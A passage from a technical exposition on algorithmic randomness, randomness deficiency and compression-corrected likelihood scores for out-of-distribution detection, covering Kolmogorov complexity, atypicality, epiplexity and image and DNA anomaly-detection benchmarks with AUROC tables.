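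Laplace also says that people sort events into classes and call an event extraordinary if its class is very small. A hundred heads in a row belongs to the small class of orderly sequences. Drawing the number 475813 from an urn of a million numbers seems ordinary because nobody puts that number in a class of its own. This definition describes how people react, but it doesn't explain why only some classes should count.

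### Rival hypotheses

In 1982, the philosopher Paul Horwich developed the idea about causes into a definition of surprise, which Baras (2019) quotes and criticises in *Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?* For Horwich, an improbable event is surprising only if it casts serious doubt on what the observer believed about the circumstances. This happens when some rival view, implausible at first, would make the event highly probable. If a die lands on five ten times in a row, the rival view is that someone has loaded it, but there is no such view for the sequence 1642346124.

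Baras objects that anyone can invent an explanation other than chance for any sequence. The sequence 3535353535 seems to need an explanation, but a loaded die would not produce it. A magician who controls the die and likes that sequence would, but we can explain 1642346124 the same way, by supposing that the magician likes that sequence instead. Without some restriction on these explanations, every sequence counts as surprising.

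Horwich requires the rival hypothesis to have a non-negligible prior probability. Baras replies that ordinary probability theory is then enough, and that calling the event surprising adds nothing. If a rival has a prior probability of 0.01 and gives the event a probability of 0.9, and the event's overall probability is 0.01, Bayes' theorem raises the rival's probability to 0.9. Baras later argued in *Calling for Explanation* (2022) that everyone should abandon the idea that some facts call for explanation.

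David Harker's *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012) raises another objection, that ten fives in a row would still surprise people, perhaps even more, if a careful inspection had ruled out every rival explanation. Baras answers that this surprise is only a feeling, and that the right conclusion would be coincidence.

A designer who uses Bayes' theorem in a monitor still has to decide how probable each rival explanation is. Ten rolls of a die have about 60 million possible outcomes. If a magician controlling the die is equally likely to favour any of them, each sequence has the same probability with a magician as without one, so no sequence is evidence of a magician. Suppose instead that one magician in ten likes to alternate between two numbers. There are 30 such sequences, so 3535353535 has a probability of 1/300 if a magician is at work, about 200,000 times its probability by chance. To avoid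 having to list every kind of magician, the designer needs a general rule that favours simple patterns in this way, and the length of a pattern's description provides one.

### Kolmogorov complexity and Martin-Löf randomness

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs *x* and stops. The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. Conditional complexity, K(x|y), has the same definition except that the program also receives *y* as input. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but most strings of a million bits have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length.

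*Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) describes Laplace's puzzle as one of the motivations for this theory. Classical probability theory does not clearly explain why only some of the equally probable strings look like plausible results of coin tosses. In the algorithmic account, a plausible string is incompressible, meaning that its complexity is close to its length.

For infinite sequences, one might call a sequence random if it passes every statistical test, such as having half heads in the long run. But then no sequence is random, because every sequence *y* fails the test "is different from *y*". In 1966 Per Martin-Löf solved this by admitting only tests that a program can carry out. No program can produce a random *y*, so the troublesome test drops out. As *Algorithmic Chaos* points out, a Martin-Löf random sequence passes all such tests, including those that nobody has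 thought of yet. An equivalent definition uses complexity. A sequence is random if there is a constant *c* such that, for every *n*,

K(x₁…xₙ) ≥ n − c.

The binary digits of π fail this condition, since one short program can produce as many of them as anyone wants.

A monitor can't use K directly, for two reasons. First, K is uncomputable. A longer search may find a shorter program, but no general method can prove that none exists. Second, K depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most a constant, which hardly matters for a string of a million bits but matters for one of 128, because a language could include a one-letter command that prints a specific token chosen by its designer.

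### Randomness deficiency

Comparing complexity with length works if all strings are equally probable. For any other model P, Vereshchagin and Shen compare complexity with surprisal. The randomness deficiency of *x* is

d(x|P) = log₂(1/P(x)) − K(x|P),

the number of bits by which the shortest description of *x* undercuts its surprisal.

A large deficiency is rare if the data really come from P. The proof rests on Kraft's inequality, which concerns codes in which no codeword is the beginning of another (prefix codes). If L(x) is the length of the codeword for *x*, then

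Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1.

To see why, imagine tossing a fair coin until the results spell out a codeword. The chance of spelling a particular codeword of length L is 2^(−L). The tosses can never spell two codewords at once, so these chances add up to at most 1. The bound on deficiency follows in three steps:

1. If *x* has a deficiency of at least *c* bits, then log₂(1/P(x)) − L(x) ≥ c.
2. Rearranging gives P(x) ≤ 2^(−c) × 2^(−L(x)).
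3. Adding this up over all such *x* gives a total probability of at most 2^(−c) × Σ 2^(−L(x)), which is at most 2^(−c).

The bound holds for K because the shortest self-delimiting programs form a prefix code. The proof uses no other property of K, so any lossless prefix code gives the same guarantee, as long as the designer fixes it before seeing the data. A monitor can therefore use a practical compressor, as some detectors for images do. It will miss patterns that the compressor cannot exploit, but its false positive rate is still at most 2^(−c).

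Vereshchagin and Shen also prove that the version with K is the largest, up to a constant, among scores that an algorithm can approximate from below and that satisfy a slightly stronger form of this guarantee.

The code must be a prefix code. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) shows that without this requirement, every string a source can produce may have a deficiency above 100 bits. Suppose a source picks a length between 1 and 1,024 at random and then produces that many random bits. A string of *n* bits has a surprisal of n + 10. If marking the end of a message takes no bits, copying the string takes only *n* bits, so every string has a deficiency of 10 bits. Under the bound, at most one string in 1,024 could have a deficiency that large. A prefix code must use additional bits to show where the string ends.

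### Scoring the token

A simple code for 32-character passages could use the first bit to choose between two formats. If it is 0, the next 128 bits give the 32 hexadecimal digits directly, for a total of 129 bits. If it is 1, the next 11 bits select one of 2,048 rules for describing patterns. One rule is "repeat a block", which uses 4 bits for the block's length and 4 bits for each digit in it. Thirty-two zeros then take 1 + 11 + 4 + 4 = 20 bits. Their surprisal is 128 bits, so their deficiency is 108 bits. The chance that a sound generator would produce a token with a deficiency of 108 bits or more is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁸.

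Another rule might use a language model that encodes English text in about 1 bit per character. The table shows the code applied to the cases from the first section and to a passage of ordinary prose.

| Case | Surprisal (bits) | Length in the fixed code (bits) | Deficiency (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits in the token's place | 128 | 129 | −1 |
| Ordinary prose where the model predicted prose | 32 | 44 | −12 |
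| Thirty-two zeros in the token's place | 128 | 20 | 108 |
| English sentence in the token's place | 634 | 44 | 590 |
| Random digits in prose | 320 | 129 | 191 |

A cut-off of 30 bits sorts every row correctly, which no cut-off on surprisal could do. At a million normal items a day, it would cause, on average, at most one false alarm every three years.

The code can also include less obvious patterns. A rule for well-known constants, which uses 10 bits to choose among 1,024 of them, describes the first 32 hexadecimal digits of π in 22 bits. These digits pass both the typicality test and the white-noise test, but their deficiency is 106 bits. A faulty generator might fill only half its output with random digits and leave the rest as zeros. A rule for this pattern, which uses 5 bits to give the number of random digits, describes such a token in 12 + 5 + 64 = 81 bits, so the token's deficiency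 is 47 bits.

A code of length L(x) corresponds to a source that produces *x* with probability 2^(−L(x)), so the deficiency is also a log-likelihood ratio, log(2^(−L(x)) / P(x)). Designing the code therefore means assigning probabilities to rival hypotheses in advance, with each 12-bit rule receiving 1/4,096. The hypothesis that a magician likes a particular ordinary-looking sequence gains nothing, because specifying that sequence takes about as many bits as the sequence itself.

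The guarantee holds only if P correctly describes normal tokens. If programmers often use zeros as a placeholder, the alarm will go off more often than the bound allows. Like any score, the deficiency can also miss a fault. A generator stuck on one ordinary-looking token would pass every time unless the code covered the whole series of tokens. Such a code could describe each repeat as "same as the last one" in only a few bits.

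### Atypicality

In *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality* (2017), Høst-Madsen, Sabeti and Walton base a working detector on the same comparison. They call a sequence atypical if its own code describes it in fewer bits than the best code for normal data. They use a practical compressor instead of K and count every bit a decoder would need to reconstruct the data.

The comparison must use the normal code's length on the actual data, not its average length. Suppose a normal source produces 1s a third of the time, and a new source produces them two thirds of the time. Both have an entropy of 0.918 bits per symbol, so a code designed for the new source has the same average length on the new data as the normal code has on normal data. But the normal code uses 1.252 bits per symbol on the new data. Over 100 symbols, the difference is 33 bits, before any overhead.

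The overhead matters most when the detector searches a long sequence for an atypical stretch. The code must announce that a stretch begins, which takes τ bits. It must also give the stretch's length *l*, which takes about log₂ l bits, and the share of 1s in it, which takes about ½ log₂ l. If the normal data are fair coin tosses, a stretch in which a fraction *p̂* are heads is atypical when

l × (1 − H(p̂)) > τ + (3/2) log₂ l,

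where H(p̂) is the entropy of a coin with that bias. With τ = 10, this flags 76 heads in 100 tosses, or about 5,320 in 10,000. The same setting thus covers short stretches that deviate strongly and long ones that deviate slightly.

Høst-Madsen and colleagues prove that the detector fails if the overhead doesn't fully account for a stretch's length. If the overhead grows only as ½ log₂ l, every toss in an endless fair sequence belongs to some atypical stretch with probability 1, because there are so many stretches that some will look odd by chance. When the overhead includes the full length term, a large enough τ makes this probability as small as desired.

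Høst-Madsen and colleagues ran one experiment with RANDU, a random-number generator that was widely used until its flaws were discovered. The normal data were 40,000 real coin tosses by two Berkeley undergraduates, with 20,217 heads. They reduced each RANDU number to a single bit, according to whether more than half of its 31 binary digits were 1s, and inserted a run of these bits among the tosses. The compressor predicted each bit from the few before it and had no information about RANDU. The inserted run was the most atypical stretch it found. This single example does not give a detection rate, and the software was too slow to search for stretches longer than a few hundred symbols.

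They also found that the code for normal data must not learn from the data it scores. They trained a compressor on a source that mostly repeated 1, 0, 1 and tested it on one that mostly repeated 1, 0, 0. When the compressor kept learning during the test, it soon described the new pattern almost as briefly as the pattern's own code did, so the detector could easily have missed the change. Freezing the compressor after training solved the problem.

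Language models have the same weakness, because they adapt as they read. With the adapting forecast from the first section, the random digits in prose have a surprisal of 146 bits instead of 320, so their deficiency drops from 191 bits to 17. A deficiency of 17 bits is still useful, because the bound allows one that large in at most one normal passage in 131,072. It also distinguishes these digits from a legitimate 40-digit commit hash, which has a higher surprisal of 160 bits but a deficiency of zero, because its code is also 160 bits long.

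### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Deficiency applies to a single object and compares its surprisal with the best possible description, however long that description takes to find. Finzi and colleagues instead consider a whole data set X and an observer with limited computing time T. Among all programs that can calculate the probability of the data within that time, they choose the program P\* that minimises

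|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of P\* is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure that the observer can learn. The second term, the expected surprisal under P\*, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures the randomness that remains. A file of random keys has a high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because "every digit is equally likely" is a short program. A file of zeros has little of either.

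Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how many bits it would take to describe the training. Before the network trains on each new batch, they record its loss, which is its surprisal at that batch. The epiplexity is approximately the area between this loss curve and the final loss:

Σ [log₂(1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ)) − log₂(1/P_M(Zᵢ))].

Here Zᵢ is a batch, Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on that batch, and P_M is the finished network. The finished network's loss on new data gives the time-bounded entropy. If the loss falls steadily from 5 to 3 bits per token over the first 100,000 tokens and then stays level, the area between the curve and the final loss is a triangle of 100,000 bits. On random hexadecimal digits, the loss stays at 4 bits per digit once the network has learned which symbols occur, so the area is small.

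The area is only a rough estimate. A stricter method trains a second network on the output of the first and adds up the KL divergences between them, but it usually takes two to ten times as long. The area tends to be several times larger than the stricter estimate, though both rank data sets similarly.

Finzi and colleagues tested these measures on cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is either on or off. At each step, a fixed rule determines every cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to take a random starting row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later.

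| Rule | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fell quickly, then levelled off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Did not improve | Maximal | None |
| 54 | Kept improving with more computing | Medium | High |

All three rules are short deterministic programs, so the starting row determines the result. An observer with enough computing time would find no randomness in any of them. Rule 30 looks random only because the language models could not work out its result.

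In another test, the researchers estimated that more than 99% of the information in CIFAR-5M, a set of small images, is random, mostly from unpredictable pixel values. This may help explain why an image's content affects its likelihood so little.

These measures are hard to use for live alarms because they require a training run for each data set. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that the usual estimators do not naturally provide a signal for each batch that takes little compute. The measures could still help an engineer decide in advance which log fields a monitor should treat as expected randomness.

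### The limit set by pseudorandom generators

A pseudorandom generator is secure if no efficient program can distinguish its output from random bits with more than a negligible advantage. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input's length. A program containing such a generator and the 128-bit seed from the first section might be only a few thousand bits long, so the million hexadecimal digits it produces have a deficiency of almost four million bits. A monitor with unlimited computing time could find this program by trying every seed.

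No efficient monitor can compress a secure pseudorandom generator's output by much, except very rarely. Suppose a fast compressor shortened the output by at least 20 bits one time in ten. By Kraft's inequality, it could shorten at most about one truly random string in a million by that much. Anyone could then run the compressor to distinguish the generator's output from random bits, which contradicts the definition of a secure generator. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output also has almost no epiplexity, the structure that a learner with limited computing time can extract from data, so training on more of it would not help a monitor with that limit.

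The conjecture that secure generators exist depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. One-way functions would not exist if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) still treated whether P equals NP as an open question in late November 2026. Many other claims about how hard problems are to compute rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal AI system had disproved this hypothesis, and published the argument with a formal version in the proof-checking language Lean. This does not show that P equals NP, as *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains.

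Many programs use faster generators that are not secure. A linear congruential generator, for instance, multiplies the last number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after dividing by a number *m*. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) reports that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to predict the output of such generators with constants that had not appeared in training. They could do this for *m* up to 2³² when *m* was the same as in training.

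Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, did the same for permuted congruential generators, which also scramble and shorten each number before outputting it. Their networks succeeded at tasks beyond any published classical attack, with *m* up to 2²². The number of outputs a network needed to predict the rest almost perfectly grew as √m.

These networks had trained on the kind of generator they were predicting. A monitor with such a network would measure a surprisal close to zero for the later outputs of a weak generator. A monitor without one would measure the maximum surprisal and find no deficiency, so it might pass access tokens that a better-equipped attacker could predict.

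## Correcting likelihood for input complexity

To calculate a randomness deficiency, a monitor needs a code that its designer fixed in advance. For images, such codes already exist as file formats. PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF can all shrink a picture without losing any information, and they work on pictures of any subject. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, used them to correct the likelihood. Their score for an image *x* with *d* values is

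S(x) = (1/d) log₂(1/*p*(x)) − L(x),

where *p* is the trained model and L(x) is the size of the compressed image in bits, divided by *d*. A high score marks the image as anomalous.

### A likelihood ratio against a compressor

As with any code, the compressed size is also the image's surprisal under an imaginary source *c* that matches the compressor. S is therefore the log-likelihood ratio between *c* and the trained model, divided by *d*. A positive score means that the compressor describes the image in fewer bits than the trained model does.

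The score multiplied by *d* is also a randomness deficiency, with a real compressor in place of the uncomputable K. If the trained model were exact, the bound on false alarms would still hold. A score of 0.01 on an image with 3,072 values is a deficiency of 31 bits, which at most one normal image in two billion would then reach. No model of photographs is exact, so an engineer has to set the cut-off using the scores of known normal images, one of the options Serrà and colleagues suggest.

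The entropy identity shows what the subtraction achieves. For images from a source *q*, the average score, multiplied by *d*, is

KL(*q*, *p*) − KL(*q*, *c*).

The entropy of *q* contributes equally to the surprisal and the compressed size, so it cancels. The score is therefore the number of bits the trained model wastes on the source, minus the number the compressor wastes. If the compressor is about equally wasteful on normal and anomalous images, the score ranks sources by how badly the model fits them, as a monitor should. If the compressor wastes far more bits on the anomalies, they can score lower than normal images.

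### How closely likelihood follows complexity

Serrà and colleagues used images of random pixels to test how complexity affects likelihood. They averaged the pixels in square blocks and enlarged the results to the original size. As the blocks grew from 1 to 32 pixels wide, the images went from pure noise to a single flat colour, and their likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose steadily.

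The researchers attribute the rise to falling complexity, but averaging also removes contrast. The standard deviation is about 74 brightness levels for a random pixel value but only 2.3 for the average of a 32 × 32 block. The flat images were therefore all close to mid-grey, and Nalisnick and colleagues had already shown that moving pixels towards mid-grey raises the likelihood. Contrast cannot be the whole explanation, because flat images in colours chosen at random from the full range still had the highest likelihood of the twelve data sets in the study.

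Across all twelve data sets, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. The flat and random images probably strengthen these correlations, since they lie at the two extremes of complexity.

Compressed size alone separated house numbers from photographs about as badly as Glow's likelihood did, with an AUROC of 0.077 against 0.083. But it scored only 0.414 on celebrity faces, where Glow scored 0.621, and 0.356 on traffic signs, where Glow scored 0.609. Glow's likelihood therefore contains some information about these images besides their complexity, and the corrected score is meant to isolate that information.

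### Results with the correction

The table gives the AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10, before and after subtracting the size of the FLIF file.

| Outside data | Glow: likelihood | Glow: corrected | PixelCNN++: likelihood | PixelCNN++: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
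| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| Random pixels | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction fixes the reversal for simple images, but helps much less with images as complex as the normal ones. Even the improvement on CIFAR-100 probably comes partly from memorisation, because Serrà and colleagues used the model's own training images as the normal data. If the model has partly memorised those images, any new image will look anomalous. Under Glow, new CIFAR-10 images scored 0.618 instead of the expected 0.5, and CIFAR-100 scored 0.736. PixelCNN++ shows little sign of memorisation, and its score for CIFAR-100 is close to chance. Some classes in CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet also overlap with those in CIFAR-10, so not every image in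 these sets is foreign.

Larger models did better on house numbers. The corrected AUROC was 0.765 for the smallest of three Glow models and 0.950 for the largest.

### Why random pixels still raise an alarm

The next table shows why subtracting the compressed size still leaves random pixels with a high surprise score, even though they barely compress. The surprisals come from the average bits per dimension that Nalisnick and colleagues measured for a Glow model trained on photographs. The compressed sizes are illustrative, except that no lossless code can average less than 8 bits per value on uniformly random pixels.

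| Image | Surprisal (bits) | Compressed size (bits) | Difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 10,600 | 13,800 | −3,200 |
| House number | 7,300 | 8,300 | −1,000 |
| Flat shade | 1,800 | 100 | 1,700 |
| Random pixels | 48,500 | 24,600 | 23,900 |

Glow assigns higher probability to images whose neighbouring pixels are similar, so it gives random pixels a surprisal of almost 16 bits per value, twice the 8 bits needed to store them uncompressed. The correction subtracts only the 8 bits that any code would need, which leaves about 8 bits as the penalty for randomness where the model predicted order. The flat shade also gets a positive score, because Glow needs 1,800 bits for an image that a compressor can describe in about 100.

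For a model trained on random pixels, the same images would be expected randomness. Their surprisal would equal their compressed size of 24,600 bits, so they would score zero. A photograph would have the same surprisal under that model but compress to 13,800 bits, so it would score 10,800. The correction therefore gives random images a score of zero only if the model was trained on that kind of randomness.

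The correction can fail when a model overestimates how random its inputs will be. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) applied it to a variational autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC for detecting random pixels fell from 1.000 to 0.032 with PNG as the compressor and 0.054 with JPEG2000, so the corrected score rated noise as more normal than photographs.

The autoencoder's short code cannot hold fine detail, so it predicts each pixel only vaguely. Its average surprisal (converted from nats to bits) was 5.9 bits per value for photographs and 8.6 for random pixels. If photographs compress to 4.5 bits per value and random pixels to 8, subtracting these leaves corrected scores of 1.4 for photographs and 0.6 for random pixels. Glow's gap in surprisal between photographs and noise was almost three times as large, enough that noise still scores higher after the subtraction. Xiao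 and colleagues add that the correction sometimes fails on noise with flow models too.

### The choice of compressor

The estimated complexity of the 32-digit access token depends heavily on the compression code. DEFLATE, the compression method used in PNG and ZIP files, has a standard code that suits short inputs. With this code, a passage without repeats takes 8 bits per character plus 10 bits to mark its beginning and end, or 266 bits for 32 characters. Thirty-two zeros take only 32 bits, because DEFLATE can write one zero and an instruction to copy it 31 times. The table applies this code to the earlier cases.

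| Case | Surprisal (bits) | DEFLATE (bits) | Difference (bits) | Deficiency with the purpose-built code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits in the token's place | 128 | 266 | −138 | −1 |
| Ordinary prose where the model predicted prose | 32 | 266 | −234 | −12 |
| Thirty-two zeros in the token's place | 128 | 32 | 96 | 108 |
| English sentence in the token's place | 634 | 266 | 368 | 590 |
| Random digits in prose | 320 | 266 | 54 | 191 |

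A cut-off of 30 bits still sorts every case correctly, but DEFLATE encodes a hexadecimal digit in 8 bits when 4 are enough, which removes most of the margin for random digits in prose. If the language model adapts as it reads, the surprisal of those digits drops to 146 bits, the difference falls to −120 bits, and the monitor misses them. It also misses the digits of π, which get the same score as a sound token. A general-purpose compressor has no model of token formats or mathematical constants.

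Results vary just as much between image compressors. With Glow trained on photographs, the corrected AUROC for house numbers was 0.787 with PNG, 0.950 with FLIF and 0.974 with JPEG2000. With Glow trained on pictures of clothes, JPEG2000 was worst at detecting handwritten digits, at 0.493, while PNG reached 0.841 and FLIF 0.997. The drop for TinyImageNet under PixelCNN++ occurred only with FLIF. PNG raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.642 to 0.657, and JPEG2000 raised it to 0.735.

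A monitor can also run several compressors and use the smallest file. Two extra bits are enough to record which of three compressors produced it, so the bound on false alarms stays almost the same. Serrà and colleagues tried this, but FLIF nearly always produced the smallest file, so the results hardly changed. Better compression does not guarantee better detection, since JPEG2000 beat FLIF on house numbers despite producing larger files. The score depends on the difference in waste between normal and anomalous images, and a compressor can reduce its total waste without reducing this difference.

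### When the normal data are simpler than the anomalies

Subtracting the compressed size always lowers the scores of complex images more than those of simple ones. This helps when the anomalies are simple. When they are more complex than the normal data, plain likelihood usually detects them already, and the correction makes them harder to detect. *Resultant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection and argues that a new score should never do worse than the likelihood it replaces.

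In their own tests on variational autoencoders, the correction did modest harm. With PNG as the compressor, it lowered the AUROC from 0.572 to 0.507 for celebrity faces against CIFAR-10, and from 0.999 to 0.993 for photographs against house numbers. Other tests found much larger losses. Kim and Yoon trained a flow on handwritten digits and tested it with pictures of clothes as the outside data. Likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.979, and subtracting the PNG size reduced it to 0.341.

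*Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, 2024) reports an even worse failure on a pair of datasets where likelihood is normally almost perfect. For models trained on house numbers, the corrected score detected photographs with an AUROC of only 0.081, whereas Kim and Yoon obtained 0.991 on the same pair. One difference is that Osada and colleagues compressed the images with JPEG2000 rather than PNG. If JPEG2000 wastes many more bits on small photographs than on house numbers, the formula above would predict such a failure, but neither paper measures the waste.

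### A second trained model as the reference

A reference model can also be a neural network. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) wanted to recognise DNA from bacteria that were unknown when a classifier was trained. They assumed an input consists of a background, such as the general mix of letters in a genome, and a part specific to the normal data. If the background dominates the likelihood, a sequence from an unknown bacterium can look normal because its background is easy to predict.

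Their method trains two models with the same architecture. One learns from the normal data. The other, the background model, learns from copies in which a random 10% to 20% of the letters have been swapped for others. The swaps destroy specific patterns but largely preserve the background. The score is

log₂ [*p*(x) / *p*₀(x)],

where *p*₀ is the background model, and a low score marks an anomaly.

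Suppose a normal sequence has 250 letters. Of these, 200 are background, with a surprisal of 1.9 bits each under both the full model and the background model. The other 50 form a characteristic pattern, with a surprisal of 1.2 bits each under the full model and 1.9 under the background model. The sequence's total surprisal under the full model is 440 bits. A foreign sequence of the same length, without the pattern but with a more predictable mix of letters, might have a surprisal of 1.7 bits per letter under both models, or 425 bits in total. The foreign sequence therefore looks more normal by likelihood, but the likelihood ratio gives it a score of zero and the normal sequence a score of 35 bits.

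Ren and colleagues tested this on DNA fragments of 250 letters. The normal data came from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the outside data from 60 classes discovered after 2016. The likelihood under a recurrent neural network had an AUROC of 0.626 and depended heavily on the share of letters that were G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria. The likelihood ratio reached 0.732, or 0.755 when they also penalised large weights in the background model, and its scores were roughly independent of that share. The best classifier-based method reached 0.697.

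An AUROC of 0.755 is still weak for a monitor. At a true positive rate of 80%, the false positive rate was 47%, down from 66% for likelihood. Classes more distantly related to the normal ones were easier to detect.

The gains on images were larger. The AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for handwritten digits against clothes, and from 0.095 to 0.930 for house numbers against photographs. For the digit and clothing images, likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels, which are mostly background, but maps of individual pixels showed that the ratio depended mainly on the objects.

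These results required some outside data for tuning. Ren and colleagues chose the share of letters to swap by testing on other anomalies, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. They also describe a way to tune on simulated anomalies when no real ones are available.

The ratio cancels whatever both models predict equally well, so it can miss an anomaly that is all background. For an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues found that the ratio detected flat images with an AUROC of only 0.470, while subtracting the compressed size detected them perfectly. A blank camera frame could therefore pass a monitor based on this ratio.

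Random noise should remain detectable, because a model trained on noisier data should assign it a higher likelihood than the full model does. Xiao and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.000 for noise, but Osada and colleagues report 0.008 for their version of the method, also with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. The score may have been reversed in the second study. Its likelihood baseline for PixelCNN++ has an AUROC of 0.019 for photographs against house numbers, while other studies find that likelihood works almost perfectly in that direction.

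In 2020, Robin Schirrmeister and colleagues proposed using a second flow, trained on a large, mixed collection of images, as a broader reference. Taking the ratio of the two models' likelihoods cancels what most pictures have in common, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels. In the comparison by Osada and colleagues, this was the only earlier method to exceed 0.60 on every test. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, it scored 0.751 on house numbers, 0.941 on celebrity faces and 0.620 on living rooms, its lowest result. Its weakness is that an anomaly unlike anything in the mixed collection can be improbable under both models. If an X-ray image had a surprisal of 12,000 bits under the model of normal photographs and 12,500 under the general one, the 500-bit difference would count as evidence that the image was normal.

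### Likelihood regret

Since the compressor correction failed on autoencoders, Xiao and colleagues designed a score for them that needs no separate reference model. An autoencoder has an encoder, which proposes a range of codes for an image, and a decoder, which turns a code into a forecast for every pixel. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the image's log-likelihood with the trained encoder and decoder.
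2. Keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder to raise the likelihood of this one image as far as possible.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again and subtract the original value.

The increase is the likelihood regret. It should be small for normal images, because the encoder has learned to find good codes for them. It can be larger for an unfamiliar image, because the encoder may produce a poor code.

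With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.193 to 0.875. Noise scored 0.994 and flat images 0.974, so the method detected both unexpected randomness and unexpected regularity. It was weaker on celebrity faces (0.714) and on LSUN, a set of scene photographs (0.691), whose texture resembles that of CIFAR-10.

The method works only if the adjustment is limited. When Xiao and colleagues adjusted the decoder as well, the model could fit any single image, and the AUROC fell to 0.195 for house numbers and 0.002 for noise.

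Both likelihoods in the comparison use the same decoder, so pixel-level detail that no code could predict affects them about equally and mostly cancels. Regret therefore measures how badly the encoder chose the code. It can miss an unfamiliar image, however strange, if the encoder happens to choose a good code for it. In tests by Li and colleagues, regret scored 0.855 at detecting house numbers when the normal data was CIFAR-10 but only 0.349 when it was CIFAR-100, so small changes in the normal data can matter a lot. Xiao and colleagues report that the adjustment adds less than 0.3 seconds per image.

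### Treating complexity as a separate variable

Subtraction assumes that each bit of compressed size should offset exactly one bit of surprisal. Li and colleagues replace it with a correction that is largest for images of normal complexity and shrinks in both directions. They measure an image's complexity *n* by how many components a standard matrix method needs to reproduce it to a set accuracy. If *n*₀ is the reference value for normal data, the correction is proportional to

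- *n*/*n*₀ when *n* is below *n*₀;
- 2 − *n*/*n*₀ when *n* is *n*₀ or above.

The method adds this correction to the log-likelihood, so a high total indicates a normal image. With *n*₀ = 20, images with *n* = 10 and *n* = 30 both get half the full correction, and unusually complex images no longer benefit from their complexity.

The full method, Resultant, also compares each image's code from the autoencoder with a distribution fitted to the codes of normal images, instead of the plain bell curve used in the standard likelihood. The AUROC rose from 0.249 to 0.945 for house numbers against CIFAR-10 and from 0.572 to 0.712 for celebrity faces, and stayed at 0.999 for photographs against house numbers. For handwritten digits against clothes, the complexity correction alone scored 0.341 and the new distribution alone scored 0.897, but together they reached 0.992.

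Li and colleagues argue that their correction cannot reduce the average gap between normal and outside data. That is true only if normal images receive, on average, at least as large a correction as outside images, which their formula does not guarantee. If half the normal images had *n* = 10 and half had *n* = 30, they would all get half the full correction, while outside images with *n* = 20 would get all of it. The correction is also no longer the length of a code, so the bound on false alarms does not apply.

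Osada and colleagues keep complexity and likelihood as two separate measurements, so they don't have to choose how much of one offsets the other. For each normal image, they record its compressed size and the log-density of the list of numbers a flow converts it into, without the volume term. They then fit a Gaussian mixture to these pairs and flag images whose pair is unlikely under the mixture.

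They use two variables because opposite effects can cancel in one. They propose that unfamiliarity pushes an image's list away from the centre of the flow's bell curve, while simplicity pulls it towards the centre. In their measurements with Glow, house numbers and photographs both ended up about 55.4 standard deviations from the centre. This contradicts Nalisnick and colleagues' conjecture that house numbers lie near the centre, and it explains why a typicality test on this distance scored only 0.479. Compressed size separates house numbers from photographs, and distance separates celebrity faces from photographs.

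With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the two-variable detector scored 0.915 on house numbers and 0.832 on celebrity faces. With ResFlow, another type of flow, it scored 0.935 and 0.999. With ResFlow trained on house numbers instead, the detector scored below 0.60 on pictures of towers.

### Comparing the corrections on one flow

Kim and Yoon tested several of these scores on the same ResFlow models, along with their own method, which adds more noise to less familiar images. The noise has a standard deviation of (1 − λ) × 0.4, where λ is the image's similarity to the closest training image, as measured by a pretrained network. A similarity of 0.9 gives a standard deviation of 0.04, and a similarity of 0.6 gives 0.16. The table gives the AUROCs for six of their ten pairs, with the normal data named first.

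| Score | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | Clothes / digits | House numbers / CIFAR-10 | CelebA / CIFAR-10 | Digits / clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.880 | 0.997 | 0.582 | 0.979 |
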